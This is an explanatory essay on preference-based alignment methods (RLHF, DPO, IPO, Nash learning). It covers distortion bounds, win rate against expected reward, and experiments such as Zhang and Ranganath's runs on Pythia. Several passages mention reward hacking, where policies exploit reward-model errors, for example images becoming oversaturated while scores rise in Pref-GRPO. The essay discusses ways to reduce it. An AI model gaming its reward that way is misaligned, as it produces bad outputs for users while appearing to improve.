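The Nash policy has a lower expected reward than the RLHF policy but beats it 50.4% of the time. The Nash policy's opponent is as good as itself and usually returns the best response. Against that response, the worst response (reward 0) and the middle one (reward 3) both lose nearly every time. Replacing the worst with the middle therefore helps the Nash policy less than returning the best response slightly more often.

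### How much average utility can votes lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much is lost by learning from votes when people disagree. For one prompt, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). β describes how reliably people choose the response they value more, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The paper assumes unlimited voters, each of whom compares one pair in the basic case.

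The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. The central quantity is

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
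|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(β) | D(β) |
| RLHF or DPO | at most D(β)², and at least about β when β is large | can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D(β) | at least D(β) |

The last row follows from an example in which the votes contain no information about which response is best. Let β = 5. About 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The two groups' votes cancel, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for any other, a ratio of 2.53. No method can identify the special response from these votes, and if there are many responses, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

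Nash learning matches this limit, and the proof is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

If u is larger, this holds because the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, and ℓ is at most 1/4. If v is larger, it holds because the curve lies below the straight line joining its values at u − v = −1 and u − v = 0. Now let π be the Nash policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility, and write U for average utility. Since π* cannot beat π more than half the time, averaging over people and responses gives

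0 ≤ W(π, π*) − 1/2 ≤ β( U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π*) ).

Therefore U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β). The argument assumes only that π* is one of the opponents in the game, so it also holds when a KL limit restricts both players to policies near the reference.

### Why the KL limit hurts RLHF

RLHF has no such guarantee because its reward reflects the comparisons in the data, and a KL limit can force it to choose between responses that the data rarely compared. *Distortion of AI Alignment* proves the exponential bound using an example with three responses. Here is a version with β = 10.

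| | Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Almost everyone likes response c best. Response a beats c 0.022% of the time, and b beats c slightly more often, 0.025% of the time, because the few people who love b vote for it every time. When a and b are compared directly, a wins 73% of the time. But if c appears in the data many thousands of times as often as a and b, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks a and b almost entirely by their results against c, so it puts b higher.

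Without a KL limit, this mistake is harmless because RLHF returns c. Now suppose there is a limit, and the reference policy returns a and b equally often but c so rarely that no policy within the limit can return it often. RLHF then moves nearly all of its probability to b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, while a has an average utility of 0.1, 500 times as much. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b and chooses a.

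If developers choose the two responses in a pair together rather than independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unlimited even for a fixed β. These results show a real weakness, but they require training data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. Developers often draw both responses in each pair from the reference policy, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* does not establish how badly RLHF can do in that case.

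The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility would not change any votes, but it would reduce the ratio between a and b from 500 to 1.2. The size of a distortion is therefore meaningful only if zero utility is meaningful.

### The case against the Nash policy

The Nash policy has the best possible worst-case bound, but it is still not sensitive to how strongly people feel. In the opening example it always returns A, although B has the higher average reward. In the example with summaries it always returns the medium length, the same mediocre answer that DPO promotes, because that length wins two comparisons with majorities of 50.3%. It does better with the users who disagreed about y₁ and y₂, where y₂ narrowly beats both other responses and the Nash policy returns it however often y₃ appears in the data.

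The bound gets worse as voters become more reliable, because a voter who never errs reveals only how they rank the options, not how strongly they prefer one to another. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that D(β) approaches 1 as choices become very noisy and grows without limit as they become certain.

Although the Nash policy can mix responses, it also gives minorities only limited protection. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it can preserve diverse answers without a penalty, but it mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner, and then, apart from ties, it mixes at least three responses. If there are only two opinions and 51% of people hold the first, the Nash policy never produces the second. When it does mix, the probability of each response depends on the margins between responses and need not match the share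 of people who favour it. Two people who ask the same question may then get different advice for reasons unrelated to either of them.

Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to test the effect on subgroups. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. For each of six overlapping groups, such as those defined by age or coffee expertise, they divided the group's average rating under its best fixed policy by its average under the trained policy, so a higher ratio means a worse result for the group. The highest ratio in any group averaged 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing coffees at random. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

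*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that Nash learning optimises against the worst-case opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. In an example with three responses, a, b and c, the Nash policy returns a, although b does much better against an opponent that picks among the three uniformly at random. However, the distortion proof relies on the policy being prepared for every opponent.

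Training is also harder, because a response's score depends on the opponent, and the opponent changes as the policy improves. In the population of three types, the best reply to always returning y₁ is y₂, the best reply to y₂ is y₃, and the best reply to y₃ is y₁. A model that kept training against its latest version could cycle through the three responses without settling. For many algorithms, only the average of all past policies approaches the Nash policy, and Zhou and colleagues note that storing and running every past version of a large language model is impractical. Other algorithms require solving a separate optimisation problem at each step, which a neural network can do only approximately, and the errors accumulate.

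Some algorithms guarantee that the final policy approaches the Nash policy of the penalised game. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps of its algorithm. With τ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues' method reduces the error by a constant factor at each step. Both guarantees assume a policy with a separate adjustable probability for every response, which no language model has.

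### What more informative feedback can reveal

Recording which votes came from the same person gives some information about intensity. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes to estimate V, the variance across people of the reward gap between two responses. If the average gap is m, the population's preference probability is approximately

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the opening example, the average gap between A and B is −0.2 and V is 5.76. The average gap alone would predict that A wins 45% of the time, and the correction raises this to 52%, closer to the true 59%. Adding the correction to DPO lets it attribute some of A's votes to disagreement instead of a higher average reward.

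Even having every type vote on every pair does not fully solve the problem for methods like DPO, which train the policy without a reward model. Shirali and colleagues found a loss that leads to the right policy with unlimited data, but they prove that any such loss can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. A developer can avoid this limit by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, but this takes more resources.

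Asking about three responses at once helps more. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that rankings of three or more responses can identify the underlying preferences, even when the rankings are incomplete. Pairwise comparisons cannot do this if each user makes only a limited number of them, even with unlimited users.

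Choices among three responses can distinguish populations that pairwise votes cannot. In one population, everyone is indifferent between a, b and c. In another, half of the people strongly prefer a to b and b to c, and the other half have the opposite ranking. Every pairwise vote splits evenly in both populations. But if people choose their favourite of the three, b gets a third of the votes in the first population and almost none in the second. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under further assumptions about how rewards depend on the features of a response.

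A developer who can identify the types can give them different policies. If there are two responses, and two equally large groups each value a different one at 1 and the other at 0, any policy shared by both groups has an average utility of one half, while giving each group its favourite achieves 1. Chidambaram and colleagues train a separate language model for each type that they infer from the data. They also give a method for combining the models into one policy that limits the largest loss to any type. In the coffee experiment, Brodkey and colleagues' own method used each person's group memberships to choose a policy, which reduced the worst group's ratio from 1.28 to 1.08.

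## What do training methods maximise, and does the choice matter in experiments?

Developers choose a loss, a number they want to make as small as possible, and adjust the network a little at a time to reduce it. The resulting model depends on the loss, the data and how well the adjustments work, so it may not be the best policy for the objective.

### The DPO and IPO losses

RLHF fits a reward and then trains a policy on it. DPO does both in one step. Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the reward gives

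r(y) = τ ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + τ ln Z.

The term τ ln Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Let y⁺ be the response that a judge chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, and define

h(π) = ln [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − ln [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)].

This measures how far a policy has moved towards y⁺ and away from y⁻, compared with the reference policy. The reward gap is then τ h(π*), and Bradley-Terry gives P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(τ h(π*)). Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy being trained and fit it to the votes:

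DPO loss = −Σ ln σ(τ h(π)).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with τ ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward.

IPO replaces the logistic curve with a squared error:

IPO loss = Σ ( h(π) − 1/(2τ) )².

Suppose that A and C are the only responses, both are equally common in the data, and judges prefer C 90% of the time. Under IPO, each vote for C pulls h, measured for C against A, towards 1/(2τ), and each vote for A pulls it towards −1/(2τ). The best fit is the weighted average, (0.9 − 0.1)/(2τ) = 0.4/τ. This equals the difference in win rate divided by τ, because C wins 70% of comparisons and A wins 30% against an opponent that returns each response half the time. DPO instead sets h to the log-odds of C being preferred to A, divided by τ, which is 2.20/τ.

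### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The DPO loss is a reward-model loss written in different notation, so DPO and RLHF lead to the same best policy under four conditions. They must use the same comparisons, and the reward model and the policy must both be flexible enough to fit any pattern. The comparisons must have a finite best fit that covers every response the reference policy can give, and RLHF's reinforcement learning step must reach its optimum. Bradley-Terry doesn't have to be true, because if it is false, both methods use the same misfitted reward.

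Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that there is a further, hidden condition: for every pair in the data, the best RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. That policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by e^(reward gap/τ), so the condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough. It fails in an earlier example, where the reference policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With τ = 1, the best policy still returns A ten times as often as C, although judges prefer C to A 90% of the time.

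In such cases, they argue, DPO rewards improvement over the reference policy rather than agreement with the judges. The reference policy returns A ninety times as often as C. A policy that returns A only twenty times as often has a lower loss on this pair, but it still favours A. The training signal also weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, so training may stall before C becomes the more likely response.

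This weakness is real, but it does not show that the two optima differ. The best RLHF policy moves the odds of C over A from 1/90 to 1/10, a factor of nine, so h = ln 9 and the DPO formula predicts that C wins 90% of the time. That matches the votes exactly, so the DPO loss on this pair is lowest at the same policy. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whichever response the best policy favours. Their proof that the optima differ then treats every pair as labelled in one direction only, so that raising h always lowers the loss. With such labels, DPO pushes h to infinity even for pairs that satisfy the condition, which is the same problem that unanimous votes cause. If a tenth of the votes go to A, raising h above ln 9 increases the loss.

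Both methods can still leave the rejected response more likely, and the paper measures how often this would happen. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and τ = 0.1, the best policy would favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The reward gap divided by τ averages only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.69. The average reward gap is therefore 0.02, at which Bradley-Terry judges would be split almost evenly. The 45.5% mostly reflects which response the reference policy already assigned a higher probability, and it would change if the rewards were on a larger scale.

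Yang and colleagues propose subtracting a margin inside the DPO loss, so that the policy has to move further towards the preferred response. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, their method won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses user queries, their method won 25.2% and DPO won 24.6%. The difference was larger when they damaged the reference policy by first training it on the rejected responses from 20% of the data. Their method then won 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and DPO won 17.2%. The margin is a deliberate departure from the RLHF objective, so these results support correcting for a bad reference policy more than they support the theorem. Reducing τ also weakens the influence of the reference policy.

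### A better loss can mean a lower win rate

Training usually stops before it reaches an optimum, so it matters whether each step towards the optimum is an improvement. Zhang and Ranganath distinguish two properties of training objectives. An objective has win rate-consistency if the policy that optimises it also has the highest win rate. It has win rate-correspondence if every improvement in the objective raises the win rate. With a KL penalty, correspondence requires every improvement either to raise the win rate or to bring the policy closer to the reference. They define win rate broadly here, as the average of any strictly increasing function of the preference probability. RLHF then has both properties under Bradley-Terry, because its objective is an average of log-odds minus the penalty.

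DPO has the right optimum but lacks correspondence, partly because it usually trains on a fixed set of responses. Suppose the reference policy returns response *a* 60% of the time and response *b* 40% of the time, the data contain only these two responses, and judges prefer *a* 90% of the time. A policy that returns *a* 9%, *b* 1% and a terrible response *c* 90% of the time has a better DPO loss than the reference policy, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of *a* and *b*. RLHF draws responses from the policy during training, so *c* would appear, and the KL penalty would be infinite because the reference policy never returns *c*.

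Fresh responses do not fully solve the problem. In another of their examples, Bradley-Terry holds, and judges prefer a to b 90% of the time and b to c 60% of the time. Each comparison uses one response from the current policy and one from the starting model, and the loss uses the exact preference probabilities. In the table, τ = 1 and the reward of c is 0.

| Probabilities of a, b and c | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model | Expected reward | KL divergence |
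|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 (starting model) | 0.69 | 50% | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 71% | 1.63 | 0.86 |

The policy in the last row has a higher win rate, a higher expected reward and a smaller KL divergence than the one above it, but a worse DPO loss. Because it almost never returns c, the DPO formula implies that b beats c 97% of the time. The true figure is 60%, and the loss penalises the overconfident prediction even though avoiding c is good for users.

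IPO and similar methods have the same weakness, because they also train on fixed pairs with a loss that is not a function of the preference probability alone. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a model by measuring win rates, not by comparing validation losses. They suggest that the mismatch between loss and win rate may also explain why it can help to stop DPO very early, long before any sign of overfitting.

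### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

A simpler method discards the rejected response in each pair and trains the model to imitate the preferred one. Zhang and Ranganath derive the exact win rate that this produces. Let both responses come from the starting model π₀, and let w(y) be the chance that y beats a random response from π₀. Response y then appears among the winners in proportion to π₀(y)w(y). The average of w is one half, so perfect imitation gives the policy

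π(y) = 2 π₀(y) w(y).

Its win rate against the starting model is Σ 2π₀(y)w(y)², or twice the average of w². Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance,

win rate = 1/2 + 2 Var(w),

averaged over prompts if there are several. If all the model's responses are equally good, imitating the winners gains nothing. In the running example, a model that returns A, B and C equally often has win rates of 0.311, 0.449 and 0.739 for its three responses. Their variance is 0.032, so fine-tuning raises the win rate from 50% to 56.4%. Always returning C would achieve 73.9%.

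Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate cannot reach 100% if the model has at least three possible responses, but the actual limit is 66.7%. Suppose a judge compares each pair among three responses drawn from the starting model. One of the three, picked at random, is the opponent's response, and the fine-tuned model returns the winner of the other two. If the three judgments form a ranking, the model loses only when the opponent has the top response, which happens one time in three. If they form a cycle, the model always loses. Its win rate is therefore two-thirds of the chance that the judgments do not form a cycle. It reaches the limit when the judge never errs and has a strict ranking, and ties are negligible, as in best-of-two sampling.

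Stricter selection can do better. Suppose a developer keeps response y with probability f(y), averaged over the responses it might face. The win rate after perfect imitation is then

1/2 + Cov(f, w) / (average of f).

The gain in win rate is larger when the filter keeps responses with high win rates and discards most of the others. In the running example, keeping only C gives a covariance of 0.080 and an average probability of being kept of 1/3. This adds 23.9 points to the win rate, bringing it to the maximum of 73.9%, but the developer discards two-thirds of the responses.

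### Reward against win rate in a controlled experiment

To compare the objectives, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human comparisons. One was Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other was the OpenAssistant dataset, in which people had ranked several responses to each prompt. For each dataset, they first made a starting model by training Pythia on all the responses, both preferred and rejected.

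Human preferences are known only through limited votes, so the researchers built a judge whose preferences they could calculate exactly. The judge was another copy of Pythia-2.8b, trained to name the better of two responses. Its choices matched the held-out human labels 68.8% of the time. The researchers averaged its answers over both orders of the responses and multiplied its log-odds by five, which turns a 60% preference into an 88% one. They then used this judge to relabel the comparisons and to measure the final win rates.

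Each objective was the average of the preference probability, its logarithm or its log-odds, minus a KL penalty with τ equal to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The preference probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, from a network that took both responses as input together, or from the exact judge. With two datasets, this makes 72 combinations, all trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The win rates below compare each trained model with its starting model on 100 test prompts, and the ± figures are the reported errors.

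| Data and source of preferences | Average of | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, exact judge | probability | 65.3 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 68.4 ± 0.9 | 45.1 ± 0.4 |
| | logarithm | 35.0 ± 1.7 | 52.7 ± 0.3 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 43.3 ± 0.7 |
| | log-odds | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 55.1 ± 1.1 | 50.3 ± 1.2 | 48.6 ± 0.4 |
| OpenAssistant, reward model | probability | 62.0 ± 3.6 | 52.0 ± 3.0 | 54.3 ± 2.2 | 50.4 ± 1.4 |
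| | logarithm | 63.1 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 3.6 | 60.9 ± 3.5 | 54.6 ± 1.3 |
| | log-odds | 62.1 ± 3.7 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | 66.7 ± 1.2 | 58.5 ± 1.8 |

No objective was consistently best across the full set of runs. Averaging the probability worked best in most runs with the exact judge on Anthropic's data, while averaging log-odds, as RLHF does, worked best in most runs with a reward model on OpenAssistant. Neither a weaker penalty nor more accurate preferences reliably helped. For example, on Anthropic's data with τ = 0.1, averaging log-odds achieved 69.4% with an imperfect reward model but only 50.3% with the exact judge.

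Some of these results can only be training failures. With the exact judge and τ = 1, the model trained on win rate won 45.1% of comparisons. The starting model has a win rate of 50% and no penalty, so training made the model worse on the test prompts, as measured by the objective it was trained to maximise.

To isolate the role of training, a further test subtracts the opponent's reward from the policy's reward. This changes the RLHF objective only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same, but it adds random noise to each training step because the opponent's response is a random draw. On Anthropic's data with τ = 0.001, the win rate was 51.8% with the subtraction and 70.5% without it. On OpenAssistant with τ = 0.1, it was 73.1% with the subtraction and 66.7% without. Two versions of the same objective can therefore differ in win rate by almost 19 percentage points, more than most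 pairs of different objectives in the table differ on the same data with the same penalty.

Across all the runs, models with a better final training loss tended to have higher win rates (p = 0.00008). The p-value was 0.13 for penalty strength and 0.97 for the source of the preferences. Comparisons between the three averages gave p-values of 0.54, 0.87 and 0.87. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that successful optimisation matters more than the choice of objective.

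However, pooling all the runs may hide effects in particular settings. On Anthropic's data with a reward model, averaging the logarithm gave a win rate below 50% at every penalty strength, while averaging log-odds always gave one above 54%. The experiment also used a small model, one algorithm and mostly default settings, so better-tuned training might reveal differences hidden by noise here.

The same experiment compared RLHF with DPO and with fine-tuning on preferred responses. Fine-tuning achieved about the win rate that the variance formula predicts. DPO matched its predicted win rate when the penalty was strong, and RLHF fell well short of its own. In theory, RLHF should achieve the highest win rate and fine-tuning the lowest, but RLHF is the hardest to train and fine-tuning the easiest. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that this is why developers often combine the methods.

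*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reported an earlier comparison on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from some of the policies trained with a preference model to those from an RLHF policy. The best results came from training against an opponent partway between the starting model and the current policy. Because the RLHF policy was trained with a reward model instead, the comparison changed the source of the training signal as well as the objective.

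### Training on win rates since 2025

In larger systems, developers have begun to use the chance of winning as the training signal. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, describes a reward model that compares the policy's response with a fixed reference answer and estimates the probability that the response is better. The model does this with the two answers in both orders and averages the results, so a response identical to the reference scores exactly one half. Training maximises this probability minus a KL penalty.

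Xu and colleagues expect this to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores for bad responses. Once a response scores far above the reference answer, raising its estimated reward further barely changes its chance of winning, so the policy gains little from exploiting these errors. They report better results than standard RLHF on internal and public tests, but their method changes both the reward model and the objective, and the contributions of the two changes can't be separated from the overall improvement alone.

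*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), a technical report from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a 3-billion-parameter model for public use whose training combined both kinds of signal. Its developers first trained it on scores for single responses, then with a reward that depended only on whether a pairwise reward model ranked its response above a reference answer.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After training on scores | After training on wins |
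|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2 (user queries) | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

Training on wins brought further gains in conversation but not in programming. This second stage used different data from the first, so it might have helped even if it had used scores again. The developers introduced it partly because they had run short of high-quality human preferences, and they made the new comparisons by pairing a strong model's responses with a weak one's.

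Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used win rates to train models that generate images. They started from GRPO, an algorithm that draws a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When the scores are close together, this division turns tiny differences into large training signals. In their runs with scores as rewards, the scores kept rising while the images became too dark or too saturated. They replaced each image's score with the proportion of the other images in the group that it beat, and reported less reward hacking and a 5.84% improvement on their own benchmark.

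Their explanation that win rates spread the rewards out cannot be complete. GRPO's adjustment turns scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and it turns the corresponding win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 into the same values. With scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.90, win rates exaggerate the small gap between the two weakest images, increasing the adjusted gap from 0.11 to 1.22. Win rates do reduce the influence of one extreme score, and a pairwise judge may rank similar images more accurately than separate scores do.

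### Where Bradley-Terry reward models remain in use

Win-rate training has not replaced Bradley-Terry reward models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls them the canonical kind of reward model. In 2026, Halpern and colleagues still describe the standard method as a Bradley-Terry reward followed by training with a KL penalty, and *IRPM* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry models as widely adopted in RLHF.

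One reason is that comparing responses takes more computation than scoring them individually. For a group of eight, a model that scores single responses needs eight evaluations, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 56. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this full comparison and a reduced version that needs 14, because it compares each response only with one randomly chosen member of the group. The full comparison estimates each response's win rate against the current policy, so the opponent changes throughout training. In the reduced version, a response's reward also depends on which member of the group was chosen as the opponent.

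Pairwise judges can also contradict themselves. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, reports that Qwen3.5-9B's pairwise judgments had an inconsistency rate of 54.7%, although its accuracy was similar whichever image came first. The paper therefore trains its reward model on pairwise preferences but gives the policy a separate score for each image. *IRPM* and *PaTaRM* (2025) similarly train language models on pairs, then have them score responses one at a time, writing out an assessment before each score. These judges need not use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they still give the policy a scalar reward to maximise.

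Developers who train on rewards often report win rates, which can be hard to separate from the rewards themselves. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains policies on a Bradley-Terry reward and uses the same reward model to estimate their win rates, as the probability that a new response scores higher than an old one. Suppose the new model's responses score 1 point higher on average, and both models' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This method gives a win rate of 76%, but judges who followed Bradley-Terry with those rewards would choose the new model's response only about 68% of the time. The method also cannot reveal reward hacking, because it counts any response that the reward model overrates as a win.

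## Which should be the goal, reward or win rate?

No experiment has yet shown that training on one of these goals reliably produces a better model, so the choice depends partly on what a developer wants the score to measure. Win rate can be measured directly from comparisons, without assumptions about how judges choose. Expected reward describes each model without reference to an opponent.

### The argument that only win rates count

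Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. They set two requirements for any rule that scores a policy using the prompts, the judges' preference probabilities and an opponent.

- **Preference-consistency.** Suppose there is one prompt, and the policy and the opponent each have one fixed response. The score must then be h(p), where p is the probability that judges prefer the policy's response and h is a strictly increasing function.
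- **Prevalence-consistency.** Each comparison must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a policy acts like π₁ 70% of the time and like π₂ otherwise, its score must be 0.7 times the score of π₁ plus 0.3 times the score of π₂. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

To prove the result, we split the prompts, the policy and the opponent into single cases, each with one prompt and two responses. By the second requirement, the overall score is the average of the scores for these cases, weighted by how often they occur. By the first, the score for each case is h(p). The score must therefore be

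average of h(P(y ≻ y′)) over prompts x, responses y from π and responses y′ from μ.

Conversely, every average of this form meets both requirements. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate.

The theorem excludes some common measures, such as how often a model gives the preferred response in a recorded pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure weights pairs by how often they appear in the data, even if the model would almost never produce either response.

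Ordinary win rate is also easier to estimate than objectives based on other choices of h. If we record a win as 1 and a loss as 0, a vote's average value is p, so the average vote is an unbiased estimate of the win rate, even with one vote per pair and even if preferences form a cycle. Average log-odds cannot be estimated this way, because whatever numbers we assign to a win and a loss, their average is a linear function of p, and log-odds are not. With several votes per pair, we can also estimate polynomials in p without bias, but no polynomial matches log-odds, which become infinite at 0 and 1. Estimating log-odds therefore requires either a model that links different pairs, such as Bradley-Terry, or accepting some bias. Win rate is also bounded, which limits the damage from an overconfident estimate.

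### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows any strictly increasing h, including log-odds if no preference is unanimous. Under Bradley-Terry, average log-odds give the same ranking of policies as expected reward, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either reward or win rate.

The earlier choice between M (the mixture of A and C) and always returning B shows this. Against an opponent that always returns B, M has the lower win rate but the higher average log-odds, 0.039 compared with 0. Both scores meet Zhang and Ranganath's requirements.

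Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge that average reward is a form of win rate under Bradley-Terry, and object that Bradley-Terry may be false. That possibility is a good reason to distrust a single reward for each response. But average log-odds can be defined whenever preferences are not unanimous, so the objection doesn't show that probabilities are better than log-odds.

The theorem also assumes that h is the same for every prompt, so equal majorities count equally whatever the subject. If h could vary, a 90% preference might add more to the score on a medical question than on a request for a joke, even if comparisons were still weighted by their frequency.

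### The case for reward

A developer who maximises expected reward doesn't have to choose an opponent or generate its responses during training. Win rate against a fixed opponent also ranks policies consistently, but changing the opponent can reverse the ranking.

Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds is almost the only score that ranks policies the same way against every opponent. Suppose rewards can take any value, and let g(t) = h(σ(t)) be the score for a reward lead of t. If the opponent's reward rises from 0 to c, the score for a response with reward r changes from g(r) to g(r − c). The order of all policies, including random ones, stays the same only if g(r − c) is a positive multiple of g(r) plus a constant. The only increasing functions with this property for every c are straight lines and exponentials.

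A straight line gives log-odds. The exponentials give scores such as the average odds of winning, or minus the average odds of losing, which can rank policies differently. Against an opponent that always returns A, M has higher average odds of winning than always returning B (3.67 compared with 2), but also higher average odds of losing (0.70 compared with 0.50). If we also require that swapping the two policies reverses the sign of the score, this excludes the exponentials and leaves only log-odds, apart from a choice of scale.

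Reward also keeps rising when a model already beats a weak opponent almost every time. At a reward lead of 5, the win rate is already 99.3%, so further improvement can add less than one percentage point. A developer who trains on win rate can switch to a stronger opponent, but win rates against the old and new opponents are not directly comparable. This advantage of reward depends on the reward model being accurate for responses much better than those people have compared, and it is least reliable for such responses.

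Reward may have another advantage when a developer must trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if a developer's priorities can be represented by averaging a number assigned to each prompt and response, those priorities stay the same only if we multiply all the numbers by the same positive factor, add a constant to all the numbers for any one prompt, or do both. The constant that Bradley-Terry comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt is therefore harmless. Doubling the rewards on only one prompt, however, would change the priorities. Expected reward is therefore the right goal only if a reward gap of 1 is equally important on every prompt.

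### Do log-odds measure how much people care?

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, presents an argument that a reward model can learn differences in utility from votes that record only which response won. Under Bradley-Terry, a larger difference makes a choice more predictable, so a model that learns to predict the choice probabilities must also learn the differences.

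This works only if judgments are equally noisy for every pair. An appendix to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model in which the preference probability is σ(μ/s), where μ is the average difference in quality and s is the scale of the noise. The reward gap is the ratio μ/s, so it can be large either because the difference is important (large μ) or because it is easy to see (small s). The next table uses invented values for three improvements to a response.

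| Improvement | Importance (μ) | Noise (s) | Reward gap | Judges who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an obvious spelling mistake | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 99% |
| Correct a subtle but dangerous medical error | 20 | 10 | 2 | 88% |
| Give better advice on a grave question that is hard to judge | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 62% |

Correcting the spelling adds 2.5 times as much reward as correcting the medical error, although it is only a twentieth as important.

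Psychologists recognised this problem long before language models existed. Researchers had built scales for handwriting and children's drawings on the principle that differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone showed that this requires every specimen to be equally ambiguous, meaning that judges' impressions vary by the same amount for each. In his example, judges' impressions vary 1.5 times as much for specimen B as for A, and 1.5 times as much for C as for B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often, but the difference in quality between C and B is 1.5 times that between B and A. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for lifted weights but an unlikely one for English compositions, which are much closer to a language model's responses.

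Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure utility from choices. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), Davidson and Marschak defined a utility function so that a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d exactly when the utility gap between a and b is at least as large as the gap between c and d. Under this definition, if someone always chooses 6 cents over 5 cents and always chooses $5,000 over nothing, the two utility gaps are equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". They suggested excluding choices that people always make the same way, but had not worked out a theory that did so. That exclusion would not be enough for Bradley-Terry rewards, because if people chose the smaller amount once in a thousand choices in both cases, both reward gaps would be 6.9.

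Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, make a more general objection. Theories of random choice start from assumptions about how often people choose each option, not how strongly they prefer it, so the resulting numbers cannot be interpreted as strengths of preference without further argument. These theories also often describe people who make mistakes or have no settled ranking, and it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference strengths.

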